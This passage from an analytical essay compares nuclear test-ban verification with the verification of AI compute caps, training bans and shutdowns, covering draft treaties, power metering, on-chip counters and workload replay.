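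NORSAR, the Norwegian seismic observatory, also found a weak signal at that time from the region around Lop Nur. The compressional waves were strong compared with the shear waves, as expected from an explosion. But an earthquake can produce the same pattern at a single station, and NORSAR had only one good station to rely on. It said it could neither confirm nor refute the American claim.

Liang reports that, in the most effective case on record, decoupling could make a test of several hundred tons look like one of less than ten tons. So the weak signal doesn't rule out the kind of test that DiNanno described, but decoupling would probably work much less well in the hard rock at Lop Nur. The public evidence doesn't show that the event was a nuclear explosion, though American officials may have better evidence that they can't release.

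The Trump administration was holding quiet talks with China while it doubted China's compliance with the test ban, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report that Political Wire's *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests* (2026) quoted in September 2026. On September 30 the United States set off chemical explosives in a Nevada tunnel to improve its ability to detect decoupled explosions, according to Reuters' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear blast* (2026). The Energy Department said it would use the data to test and refine its detection methods.

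### The case for a threshold

These difficulties are an argument for a cap, because a verifier can ignore small events if the treaty allows small explosions. Under a 150 kt limit, verifiers would not have to find out what happened at Lop Nur in June 2020, because an event that small would be lawful even if it was nuclear. They also would not have to decide whether a Russian experiment was slightly supercritical. Countries that test openly can also announce their larger tests and let the other side measure them at close range, as the 1990 protocol provided.

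This argument persuaded American officials in 1993. According to Péczeli and Goodwin, the government agencies involved unanimously recommended a test-ban treaty with a 1 kt limit and an initial term of ten years. All of them, including the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, were confident they could verify it, and they thought this would help get the treaty through the Senate.

The *Washington Post* reported the proposed limit on the morning of the meeting to decide on it. Senators and disarmament groups protested that the government was giving up on a real ban. At the meeting, Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary argued for zero, and the Pentagon's representatives deferred to her department because it was responsible for maintaining the weapons. Parts of the Pentagon kept arguing for 1 kt until 1995, when President Clinton announced that he would support a zero-yield treaty.

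A 1 kt cap would have removed the disputes about hydronuclear tests but brought back the problem of estimating yield. Estimates are less accurate for small explosions, and hydrodynamic measurement doesn't work at such low yields. A country could also muffle a test of several kilotons by decoupling it, so that it produced the same signal as a lawful test of less than 1 kt. Because the testing country would control this bias, the verifier could not remove it by averaging more tests or by calibrating with unmuffled explosions.

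A low cap also weakens some of the evidence that would prove a violation of a ban. If a country may test up to 1 kt, radioactive xenon near its test site shows only that it did something permitted. Under a ban, the same gas would prove a violation if analysts could trace it to an explosion there.

The advantage of a cap therefore depends on how far the limit is above the detection floor:

| Limit | Multiple of the 0.5 kt level | Main difficulty for the verifier |
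|---|---|---|
| 150 kt | 300 | Estimating the yields of tests near the limit |
| 10 kt | 20 | Estimating yields with less accurate methods |
| 1 kt | 2 | Estimating yields and finding muffled tests |
| Zero | Below the floor | Finding and identifying small tests, and telling supercritical experiments from subcritical ones |

The Office of Technology Assessment also found that tests were harder to monitor at lower yields. It thought seismologists could readily monitor tests above 10 kt. Most experts it consulted believed a good network inside the Soviet Union could support a limit of around 5 kt if the treaty also restricted opportunities for decoupling, but individual opinions ranged from 1 to 10 kt. It found no convincing evidence that anyone could confidently identify muffled tests below 1 or 2 kt with the technology of the time.

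### Accuracy and sensitivity

Verifying a cap requires accurate measurement near the limit, while verifying a ban requires detecting very small violations, so better equipment for one task may do little for the other. Hundreds of extra seismometers could help analysts find a 50-tonne test, but they would not remove a bias in the yield estimate for a 160 kt test.

Measuring yield accurately is the harder task when a country openly tests close to a high limit in rock that the verifier has not calibrated. The United States faced this problem with Soviet tests in Kazakhstan before 1988. The verifier needs less accuracy if the country stays far below the limit, and can achieve it more easily if the country allows measurements on site.

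Detecting violations is the harder requirement when they can be small, when a country can weaken their signals or test at an unfamiliar site, and when inspectors can't visit. These conditions all apply to the CTBT while it is not in force. Inspections could help investigate a suspicious seismic event, but a hydronuclear test might produce no signal to guide inspectors to the site.

The sensitivity needed to verify a ban also depends on what a country could gain from undetected tests. In 1999 Defense Secretary William Cohen told the Senate that the United States would not detect every concealed test, but would detect testing on a scale that could undermine the US nuclear deterrent. Supporters of the treaty added that a government considering a secret test could not be sure it would go undetected. Opponents replied that decoupling was well understood and that Russia and China might already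 be using it. The Senate rejected the treaty by 51 votes to 48.

Later technical work supports Cohen for the smallest tests. In 2012, the National Academies could not identify any significant advantage from testing below 1 ton. But Liang cites the same study's finding that tests between 100 tons and 1 kt could help a country improve its weapon designs and check some untested ones. Part of that range is below the 500 tonnes that the CTBTO can identify worldwide, though seismologists could probably detect much smaller explosions at a known test site. A verifier concerned only with militarily useful tests would still need to be able to find explosions of about 100 tonnes wherever a country might hold them, including places where it had never tested before.

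## What an AI shutdown, a training ban and a compute cap each require

People use the word "pause" for at least four different rules about AI, and each requires a verifier to check something different. Under a shutdown, operators must switch off their AI chips, so the verifier checks whether any are running. Under a training ban, operators may keep answering users with existing models (inference) but may not train new ones, so the verifier has to find out what kind of work the chips are doing. A cap on capacity limits how much computing power a site or an operator may have, so the verifier counts chips. A cap on training compute limits the number of operations that go into one model, and the verifier has to add them up.

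| Rule | Question for the verifier | Nearest task in arms control |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | Are the chips running? | Detecting a nuclear test |
| Training ban that permits inference | What kind of work are the chips doing? | Telling a test from an earthquake or a mine blast |
| Cap on capacity | How many chips are there, and how fast are they? | Counting missiles and launchers |
| Cap on training compute | How many operations did one run use? | Estimating a yield |

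The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) similarly lists the properties of a training run, the uses of a model at inference time, and the size and speed of computing resources as separate claims that a verifier might need to check.

Two bills that Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in 2026 would require officials to check very different things. Heffernan (2026), who fiercely opposes both, describes them in *Democrats' AI Spending Curtailment*. The first would stop anyone building or upgrading AI data centres in the United States, including any site above 20 megawatts designed for dense server racks or liquid cooling. Officials could check most of that from building permits and power connections. The second would bar anyone from training, modifying or fine-tuning an AI system already trained with 10^25 or more operations until a new federal department had issued safety rules. To apply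 it to a model, officials would have to know how many operations went into training that model, perhaps years earlier. Once they knew the model had reached the threshold, the rule would work as a ban, because any further training would break it.

### Switching the chips off

A shutdown is the closest AI counterpart of a complete test ban. Any work by a covered chip breaks the rule, so nobody has to estimate how much work it did. The check is also fairly simple at a site the verifier already knows about. Busy AI chips draw so much power that a few inspectors with an electricity meter can tell whether they are running. The inspectors don't need to see the operator's software, data or models, which a company or government would most want to hide.

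Koopmanschap and Barten treat a complete shutdown as a last resort that still works when other checks leave doubt. If the chips are already in monitored buildings under a treaty, the operator can cut power to a whole building from one point. Their analysis covers only technical feasibility, so it leaves out the larger obstacle, that a shutdown would also end services that people and businesses pay for.

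A shutdown has a similar weakness to the 1996 test ban. Meters at known sites can't detect chips in a building the verifier hasn't found, just as a seismic network can miss a small test.

Preparing a nuclear test takes weeks of drilling, which satellites can often see, but idle chips can start again as soon as someone restores the power. A site with 100,000 H100-equivalents could perform 10^24 operations in under three hours at peak speed. An inspector who finds the site dark one day therefore knows little about the next, so checks have to be continuous.

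Destroying the chips would create a longer delay. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that a country might need a decade or more to rebuild if governments dismantled both the existing chips and the industry that makes them. Their proposal keeps the chips so that people can continue using today's models.

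### Banning training while services run

*Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026), a podcast episode from the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, presents a training ban as the mild option. According to the episode, governments could stop companies building anything more powerful "tomorrow", and people could go on using ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini exactly as before. This fairly describes what a ban would forbid, but a foreign verifier would face data centres full of working chips and the operator's assurance that none of them was training anything.

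In its *Summary* (2026) of ways to verify AI agreements, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, points out that most chips that run AI models can also train them. Others therefore need some way to check a state's claim that it uses its chips only for inference. Seismologists had a similar task when they sorted nuclear tests from earthquakes and quarry blasts, but they could use the shape of the seismic waves. A satellite image of a data centre has no comparable feature that shows whether the chips inside are training models or running them.

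An inspector inside the building may learn little more. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford, points out that someone standing in the same room as a computer can learn "essentially nothing" about its computations without special tools.

Training and inference also overlap. In reinforcement learning, a common stage of training, a model first runs inference to produce many answers, and the developers' software then adjusts the model according to how good the answers were. An operator could therefore do a large part of a training run on chips that only generate text, and the verifier would have to find out what the text was used for.

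AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* is much more hopeful. Inspectors would have the operator's digital records, work alongside its employees, question them and examine the hardware by hand. According to the article, hiding an unapproved run from them would be like trying to take off from an airport without air-traffic control noticing.

This conflicts less with the Oxford group's point than it seems to, since inspectors can learn things from an organisation's staff and records that they can't learn from its machines. A large run needs engineers, data and weeks of reserved chips, and somebody usually talks or leaves a record. But the airport comparison makes detection sound easier than it is, because a plane on a runway is easy to recognise, while an unapproved run on chips that are already busy looks like the other work around it. The method also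 depends on employees feeling safe answering a foreign inspector's questions, and a government that had ordered the cheating would try to make sure they didn't.

One technical approach is to require operators to prove what their chips produced. In November 2026, Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* described FlashProve, a tool from the AI company Anthropic and its academic and industry collaborators that generates a cryptographic proof that a particular model produced a particular reply. The developers tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with about 400 billion adjustable values. Checking the proof for a request of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words) took about 17 seconds.

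Making the proofs took about 72 times as much chip time as answering users normally, and about 94 times at the heaviest load the developers tried. A site that needs 1,000 chips to answer its users would need roughly 72,000 more to prove every answer. A verifier could instead ask for proofs of a random sample, and proving one reply in 1,000 would add less than 10% to the chip time. But the proofs cover only the replies, so an operator could prove every sampled answer honestly while other chips in the same building trained a new model.

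### The numbers in the draft agreements

Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison includes four draft agreements with compute thresholds, all from 2025: the MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre.

| Draft | Strict cap on one training run | Strict cap on rate | Monitoring or licensing starts at |
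|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | None | 10^22 FLOP, or more than 16 H100-equivalents |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | None | No figure |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^19 FLOP/s | 10^25 FLOP, or 10^17 FLOP/s |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^20 FLOP/s | 10^25 FLOP, or 10^18 FLOP/s |

The strict caps on a training run differ by a factor of 1,000. If nuclear yield limits varied as much, they could range from 150 kt down to 0.15 kt, which is less than the international monitoring network can identify everywhere in the world. The same methods probably could not verify both the highest and lowest caps in such a range.

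A cap on the rate of computation can support a cap on the total by making the total cap slow to reach. A developer using the maximum hardware that *A Narrow Path* allows, 10^19 operations per second, for a single run would need more than three years at peak speed to pass 10^27 operations. At Aguirre's higher limit of 10^20, it would take about 116 days. These are minimum times, and they hold only if the developer doesn't add hardware from elsewhere.

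Chips are easier to count than operations because they are physical objects that persist between inspections, but deciding which chips belong together is difficult. Scher and colleagues count chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, if links faster than 25 gigabits per second connect their machines, or if a network lets them share a job. Three servers with eight H100s each, in the same building, therefore count as a cluster of 24 chips even if they aren't connected.

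### A site with 10,000 chips

Suppose a satellite finds a data centre that draws about 10 megawatts, and the verifier concludes that it holds 10,000 H100-equivalents. At peak, the chips perform 10^19 operations per second between them. The shortest time in which they could break a cap is the cap divided by that rate. For the three strict caps in the drafts, and for sites ten times smaller and ten times larger, this gives:

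| Cap on one run | 1,000 chips | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 12 days | 28 hours | 3 hours |
| 10^25 FLOP | 116 days | 12 days | 28 hours |
| 10^27 FLOP | 32 years | 3.2 years | 116 days |

Under a cap of 10^24 or 10^25, the satellite picture can't show whether the owner complied. The owner could have broken either limit within the past fortnight or spent the whole year serving customers. Under a cap of 10^27, the same picture is enough to rule out a violation by that site alone within a year, because its chips couldn't have done that much computation in that time, whatever they were running.

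The usual argument that caps are harder to verify than bans assumes that the verifier must measure each event to tell whether it exceeds the cap. For some AI caps, the verifier can tell from the size of the hardware before a training run starts. In nuclear testing, a satellite photograph of a shaft reveals very little about the bomb at the bottom, so a verifier had to measure even a 20 kt test before ignoring it.

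The site in this example falls short of 10^27 in one year by a factor of only about three, and several things could reduce that margin. Newer chips perform more operations per watt than the H100, so a verifier who infers capacity from megawatts may underestimate it. Applying an old ratio to new chips is the same kind of mistake as assuming that Kazakhstan's rock was like Nevada's, and averaging over more data centres won't correct it. Four such sites working together could also pass 10^27 in under ten months. A single site with 100,000 chips needs only four months, so at the largest data centres even the highest cap requires some way to measure, or at least observe, the work.

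The table also indicates how often inspectors would have to visit a 10,000-chip site if periodic visits were the only check. A cap of 10^24 would require a visit every day, and a cap of 10^27 would require one every year or two, provided that each visit could establish what the chips had done since the last.

### Why a training run is harder to pin down than an explosion

Many countries can record the seismic waves from a nuclear test, so rivals who dispute its yield are at least arguing about the same event. A training run lasts for weeks or months and emits no single signal that a distant instrument could detect and convert into a count of operations. At a busy site, the chips would have drawn the same power without the run.

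Developers can also split a training run across several sites. If ten sites each contribute 2 × 10^23 operations to the same model, each site stays well below a cap of 10^24, but the total is twice the cap. To detect the violation, the verifier has to establish that the sites are training the same model.

The 1976 treaty's limit on the combined yield of a salvo dealt with a simple version of this problem. The explosions in a salvo are close together in time and place, but the parts of a training run can be months and continents apart.

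A bomb's yield is a physical quantity, however badly it is measured, but the size of a training run depends partly on what is counted. A developer usually makes failed attempts and runs small experiments first, and fine-tunes the model afterwards. Scher and colleagues define a training run to include fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and large searches for good settings if these change the model's parameters. But their limit applies to each run, and neither their definitions nor their article on training requires successive rounds of post-training (any training after the first main stage) to be added together. A developer could in principle put one model through many rounds, each below the limit. International inspectors would have to approve any round above 10^22 operations and would probably notice, but the text might not clearly support an objection.

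Training is slow enough that inspectors who find a run halfway to the cap can still stop it, and the partly trained model and the operator's records remain as evidence. Nobody can halt a nuclear test that turns out to exceed the limit.

### The MIRI draft

The agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted in November 2025 combines all four kinds of rule. It is meant to prevent artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at every mental task, until people know how to build it safely. The United States and China would lead the coalition, and each could veto decisions by the technical body running inspections.

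The agreement would forbid training runs above 10^24 operations, a limit that several existing models exceed. The drafters put DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, at about 3 × 10^24 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10^24. They defend the low limit by arguing that nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous. Earlier treaties also set limits below what countries already had. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, for example, obliged the United States and other naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships.

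A separate limit of 10^23 applies to post-training, including any further training of models that predate the agreement. Between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24 by the middle of 2025, and anyone could download many of them. The drafters accept that governments can't stop people from using those models, but think they can stop people from improving them much.

A developer needs permission for a training run that uses between 10^22 and 10^24 operations. The developer's government must report the run to the technical body before it starts, and provide the training code, access to the data and an estimate of the total operations. American and Chinese inspectors must be present at the site and approve the run in writing. They check that the code uses only methods from an approved list. The technical body can ask for copies of the model during training and order the developer to stop.

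The gap between the reporting threshold of 10^22 and the strict cap of 10^24 makes the verifier's task easier. A developer who wants to break the cap secretly has to hide a run at least 100 times the reporting threshold. If errors were random, an estimate accurate only to a factor of ten would almost never put such a run below 10^22. The 1990 protocol on nuclear tests also used two thresholds, but they were closer together, at 50 kt and 150 kt. Approved runs close to 10^24 still need an accurate count, but for those the inspectors are on site and have the code.

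The capacity rule limits the size of unmonitored clusters. Any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, which would have cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility. Governments would have 120 days to gather and register these clusters. Each H100 counts as 989 trillion operations per second, so 16 of them running at peak would take about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24. The drafters conclude that an illegally large training run on unmonitored chips would be impractically slow.

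That is reasonable for the main cap but much less so for the post-training limit. The same 16 chips could pass 10^23 operations in about 73 days at peak speed, or five months at half speed. Someone with half a million dollars and a downloaded model could therefore break the rule without owning enough chips to come under inspection. The numbers are provisional, and the drafters say they need more study.

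The draft also has to define an operation. Chips can work with numbers of different lengths, and they process shorter ones faster. An H100 performs about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on the 16-bit numbers used for the 989 trillion figure. Under the draft, the verifier counts the operations performed or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so a developer can't shrink the total by switching to shorter numbers. At 8 bits, the 10,000-chip site would pass 10^24 in about 14 hours and 10^27 in about 19 months, which uses up most of its threefold margin.

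Scher and colleagues cite the 150 kt limit on nuclear tests as a precedent, arguing that numerical limits prevent disputes over the meaning of vaguer language. The test treaty avoided arguments about what "150 kilotons" meant, but the two governments still argued for years about how to measure it. Scher and colleagues say that operations are "relatively easy to define and measure". That may be true of an inspected run whose operator cooperates, but it is much less obvious for a run that someone is hiding.

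The draft also estimates how fast the cap would have to fall as algorithms improve. The number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling by a factor of three each year. At that rate, the strict threshold would have to drop to the present reporting threshold in a little over four years, and the 16-chip limit would fall to the level of home computers. The draft therefore adds a ban on research into better training methods. This ban would be checked through intelligence work, interviews with researchers and whistleblower protection, none of which involves counting.

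When inspectors can't tell what a set of chips is doing, the seventh article of the MIRI draft requires a shutdown. As Koopmanschap and Barten summarise it, the hardware stays off and the verifier continuously confirms that it is off. The owner of an unverifiable data centre thus loses the use of it, which gives the owner a strong reason to accept better monitoring. Uncertainty therefore counts against the operator, whereas in a test treaty an uncertain measurement counted against the verifier.

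### What a pause agreed today would involve

How much of the world's computing would have to shut down depends on how well inspectors can check running chips with existing tools. David (in Somerville) concluded in *Recent work on AI workload verification* (December 1, 2026) that the technical tools were not ready. He wrote that a treaty to pause training "would probably mean shutting data centers down" and relying on inspectors and satellites, and that better tools would later allow the data centers to reopen. He describes himself as a non-expert, but specialists give a similar account of the technology.

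Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a joint paper by Chinese and Western researchers, found that the available verification methods vary in maturity and need more research and testing. Ben Harack and colleagues describe one of the more developed plans in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025). It would first require building special verification hardware for data centres and a separate data centre that both sides trust, where they could run checks without exposing each other's secrets.

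A pause might not require every site to shut down. The MIRI draft would begin with inspectors who have constant physical access to the chips, and it predicts that this would be enough for some inference to continue. Nobody has tested whether a rival government would accept those inspectors' word about tens of thousands of chips in use, so that is a matter of judgement. The claim from 80,000 Hours that services could carry on exactly as before is more convincing when a government is restricting its own companies, because it can demand records and prosecute people who falsify them.

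David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump on AI, rejects the idea of any verifiable deal with China. "We don't have trust and we can't verify," he said, according to the Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). He contrasted this with the Cold War, when he thought verification was possible, but in the early 1980s the Reagan administration had the same doubt about the limit on Soviet nuclear tests. His case is strong against a promise not to train on chips that keep running, at least with the tools of 2026, but weak against a shutdown of known sites, which an electricity meter can check.

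Governments can negotiate how much certainty they require. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* reports that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a complete test ban and the United States asked for seven. Each number reflected how much doubt the government would accept, and neither came from seismologists. The talks on a complete ban failed.

The article considers a weaker agreement under which Washington and Beijing would each declare training runs above a set size in advance and let the other monitor them. Training could continue at any scale. A verifier would still have to estimate the compute used in an undeclared run to judge whether it had exceeded that size. A missed run would give the other side less warning, but would not by itself mean that its rival had built a forbidden model. The article suggests that better monitoring would not necessarily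 make such an agreement safer, because every improvement in what inspectors can see may also expose more of the other side's legitimate secrets.

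## Measuring how many operations were performed

Suppose an operator opens a declared data centre to inspectors. It reports that it trained one model there with 8 × 10^23 operations, under a cap of 10^24, and that the chips spent the rest of the month answering users' questions. To check the reported operation count, the inspectors need a measurement like those the seismograph and the crushed cable provide for nuclear tests. Researchers have proposed metering electricity, putting counters on the chips, repeating a sample of the declared work, and recording the data that enters and leaves the building.

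### Electric power

Every operation costs energy, so the electricity a chip uses limits how much it can have computed. The verifier can also install and guard a meter without relying on the operator's chips or software. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, a preprint from November 2026, measured how much such a meter can establish. They describe a chip's power with one equation:

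P = r × F + P0

P is the power in watts, F is the number of operations per second, and r is the energy that each operation costs. P0 is the overhead, the power the machine draws however little it computes, for example through leakage in its circuits and through cooling. Over a whole period, the number of operations C follows from the total energy E and the overhead energy E0:

C = (E − E0) / r

The meter supplies only E. A verifier who assumes a value of r that is twice too high will get half the true count.

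To find out how much r varies, the team ran matrix multiplication, the main arithmetic in AI models, on one Nvidia A100, the generation before the H100. They knew the true number of operations because the size of the matrices determines it. They measured the energy used in all 60 combinations of five number formats, two ways of supplying the numbers from memory and six kinds of values to multiply.

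The energy per operation ranged from 0.79 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), a factor of 25. Each figure is the chip's total energy divided by its operations, so it includes overhead. A chip that averages 240 watts for a day uses about 21 million joules. That is enough for about 10^18 operations at 19.5 picojoules each, or about 2.6 × 10^19 at 0.79 picojoules each.

Most of the range came from the number format. Changing the format alone altered the energy per operation by a factor of 13.5, while changing the values altered it by a factor of 1.9 and changing the memory arrangement by only 4%. Operations on 16-bit numbers, which developers commonly use for training, took between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules each. Even if a verifier is sure that a developer used this format, the same energy reading could therefore correspond to operation counts that differ by a factor of two.

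### What a power reading leaves open

Kimpson and colleagues then assumed that the verifier had confirmed, by some other means, that the declared work took place in the declared number format. They asked how much extra work the chip could have done without contradicting the meter's reading.

A declared 10^18 operations in a 16-bit format might have used from 1.10 to 2.19 million joules. The least energy the team measured for an additional operation was 0.51 picojoules, so the difference would be enough for about 2.1 × 10^18 more. Uncertainty in the overhead would leave room for still more. Machine time sets a separate limit. If the declared work kept the chip busy at full speed for the whole period, there was no time for anything else, whatever the meter recorded.

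The team expresses the result as a share of the machine's capacity, the number of operations it could have performed over the whole period in the declared format. In the worst case, the team could not use the power trace to rule out undeclared work equal to 1.16 times that capacity. The share can exceed 1 because chips perform operations on shorter numbers faster. With more information and more assumptions, the share falls to 0.059.

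These shares come from single chips, and nobody has shown that they hold for a whole building. As a rough illustration, the table applies them to the site with 10,000 H100-equivalents and shows how long the work that the meter can't exclude would take to reach each proposed cap.

| What the verifier knows or assumes, cumulatively | Share not excluded | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
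| Total energy, and the number format of the declared work | 1.16 | 24 hours | 10 days | 2.7 years |
| What the declared work costs per operation, from repeating it | 0.34 | 3.4 days | 34 days | 9 years |
| Undeclared work would cost as much per operation as a measured piece of a language model | 0.071 | 16 days | 5 months | 45 years |
| The chip's overhead is that of a machine already in use | 0.059 | 20 days | 6 months | 54 years |

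In the top row, the meter adds little to a count of the chips. The chip count alone gave minimum times of 28 hours, 12 days and 3.2 years for 16-bit arithmetic, and about half that for 8-bit arithmetic. In the bottom row the meter is far more useful, but anyone who reads it less often than about once every three weeks still could not verify a cap of 10^24.

The lower rows also depend on conditions that verifiers can't yet meet. Repeating the declared work brings the share down to 0.34 only if the verifier knows the clock speed of the operator's chips, because the voltage, and so the energy per operation, changes with clock speed. Kimpson and colleagues know of no deployable way to determine the clock speed from outside, and without it the share stays at about 1. The drop from 0.34 to 0.071 depends on an assumption about what a dishonest operator would run. The researchers present this result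 as a case study because they measured only two configurations of one layer from one model.

The study has other limits. The platform didn't let the team set the clock speed, so they took its effect, a factor of about 1.5, from the literature. They also read the energy from the A100's own counter, whereas a verifier would use an outside meter that also registers cooling and power-supply losses. Both limits probably make the real uncertainty wider. On the other hand, the calculation sets every unknown to its least favourable value at once, which may be impossible on a real machine. In a separate experiment on another A100, the team confirmed that the true worst case was at least 0.41. For a verifier with a meter and a confirmed number format, the worst case for this chip therefore lies between 0.41 and 1.16.

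### Rock and chips

A seismologist estimating a nuclear test's yield and a verifier estimating a training run's operations from a power meter both need a conversion factor that they can't get from the signal itself. For Soviet tests in Kazakhstan, that factor depended on the underlying rock, which didn't change between tests, so one calibration explosion could serve for many tests in the same part of the site.

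Chips are easier to calibrate than rock in one respect. American seismologists couldn't study the Kazakh mantle in Nevada, but a verifier can buy the same model of chip as the operator and test it at home. When Kimpson and colleagues repeated their measurements on three more A100s, the results agreed to within 2 or 3%.

The energy used per operation depends on what the chip is doing, which the operator controls. A calibration made on one workload may be wrong for another. Averaging months of readings doesn't solve this, because the errors aren't necessarily random and so may not cancel out.

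The closer parallel is hydrodynamic measurement, where the testing country controlled the layout of the device and its canister, which could change the apparent yield. To address this, the 1990 protocols restricted the testing country, for example by requiring a reference test with a standard layout. An AI agreement could restrict operators in the same way. Kimpson and colleagues mention one such rule, which would fix the clock speed of the chips at a facility. Such rules would improve the count but leave the operator with somewhat less speed or flexibility.

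Electrical measurements may be more useful for identifying the kind of work. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a sensor to a power cable of one Nvidia H200 and recorded about 23 hours of current while the chip was idle, training or answering requests. He fitted a statistical model to the permitted work only, and it flagged nearly all the undeclared training. The check depends on a sound reference recording of the permitted work, and the test used only one chip and a small AI model with 168 million adjustable values. The sensor did not count operations, so it could help enforce a ban on training but not a cap.

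### Counters on the chip

A counter inside the chip avoids the conversion factor altogether, because it registers operations directly. The H100 already has counters for operations, instructions and data traffic. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, describes three ways to build a meter that a treaty could use:

- Adapting the existing counters is cheapest. But manufacturers designed them for finding faults, and the chip's own control software can access them, so Ansari considers this the weakest option against a determined operator.
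- Thousands of small security blocks, spread over the chip, could each hold an allowance that shrinks as the chip computes. With 10,000 blocks of up to 40,000 transistors, they would take up about half a percent of an H100.
- A separate "guarantee processor" could sit with the AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure and monitor every instruction and all data passing in or out. It would be easier to protect physically, but it would also be a single point of failure, and nobody has published an estimate of how much it would slow the chip down.

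Counting the operations on each chip does not give the total for each model. A run of 10^24 operations on 10,000 chips needs only 10^20 from each, which an H100 can perform in 28 hours, so the meter has to record which model the operations were used to train.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes a solution based on receipts.

In this 2025 design, each guarantee processor records how much computation went into an intermediate result and passes the figure on with the result. A verifier can follow the receipts back to the random numbers that training started from and add up the amounts.

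The sum must not count the same work twice. Suppose one chip spends 3 × 10^20 operations on a partial result, and two other chips each use that result and add 10^20 operations of their own. A fourth chip then combines their outputs. Adding the totals on the two incoming receipts gives 8 × 10^20, but the first three chips performed only 5 × 10^20. The receipts therefore have to list their sources. According to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a log covering a million separate sources would take up roughly 30 megabytes, which is trivial for a data centre.

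Receipts would close the gap in the MIRI draft about repeated rounds of post-training, since the total would include every earlier round. They could also record which data went into a model, which would give evidence about the kind of work as well as the amount. That evidence matters because an operator's claim that 80% of a site serves customers and 20% trains models needs to be checked.

The verifier has to trust the chip, its designer and the factory that made it. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the American research organisation RAND, regard this as the main weakness of on-chip methods, especially between the United States and China. The security record of ordinary chips supports their concern. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies for protecting data and software on a chip. Manufacturers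 usually can't repair hardware flaws after production, and Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

Ansari says on-chip metering still requires research and development. He cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop it, and that it would take 4 more years for enough of the new chips to be in use. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah and colleagues also expect chips that stop at a fixed number of operations to be several years away, because companies would have to redesign their chips or retrofit old ones. If the cap had to fall by a factor of three each year to keep up with better algorithms, as the MIRI draft estimates, a cap of 10^24 operations would have fallen to between 2.4 × 10^21 and 1.5 × 10^20 by the time the meters were widespread.

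### Repeating part of the declared work

A verifier can also check a declaration by redoing some of the work. During a training run, developers regularly save copies of the unfinished model, called checkpoints. The verifier picks pairs of neighbouring checkpoints at random, loads the earlier one onto chips it trusts, repeats the training steps in between and compares the result with the later one. For inference, it reruns the model on some of the users' requests.

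A small sample goes a long way. If a fraction p of the segments is false and the verifier checks k of them at random, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If 10% of the segments are false, checking 30 at random gives a 96% chance of finding at least one false segment. For a run of 10^24 operations saved in 1,000 equal segments, checking 30 would take 3 × 10^22 operations, or about a week on 100 H100s at half of peak speed. Repeating a user's request takes about as much computation as answering it the first time, whereas the FlashProve prototype took 72 times as much.

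With this method, the verifier can determine both the kind and the amount of the declared work, because it has the code and can count the operations. Baker and colleagues suggest running the checks on a "trusted cluster". The verifier would supply and guard the chips, and the operator would control what information leaves the room, so that its models and data stay secret.

Chips can produce slightly different results from the same instructions, so the verifier has to distinguish ordinary variation from a false record. In some experiments, that variation was small compared with the signs of cheating, but Baker and colleagues note that researchers have tested these methods only to a limited extent, and that it is unclear which combination of checks would be sufficient. Reinforcement learning makes verification harder, because the model produces its own training data during training and the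 verifier can't require that data to be in a random order.

The total also depends on which operations are counted. Chips often perform the same calculation twice during training, because repeating it can be more efficient than storing the answer. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives an example in which an operator declares a run of 10^25 operations, but the chips performed 1.5 × 10^25. Electricity use reflects the larger figure, while a calculation from the model's design gives the smaller. Neither figure is false, so a treaty with a cap of 1.2 × 10^25 would have to specify which one applies.

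Repeating the declared work cannot detect work that the operator left out. To look for omitted work, the verifier can compare the declared operations with the time the chips were busy, but it must know how efficiently the chips ran. Baker and colleagues report that chips run at anywhere from below 1% to around 90% of their peak speed, depending on the work, and that training often reaches about 50%.

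At 50% efficiency, the 10,000-chip site would need about 56 hours for a run of 10^24 operations. If its chips were busy for 100 hours, the verifier must explain the other 44, which would be enough for another 8 × 10^23 operations. The operator may have used that time for something else, or its engineers may have achieved only 28% efficiency instead of 50%. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier could help honest operators reach the expected efficiency, possibly for a fee, since the operators would save money. That would reduce false alarms, but it would also give technical advice to a rival.

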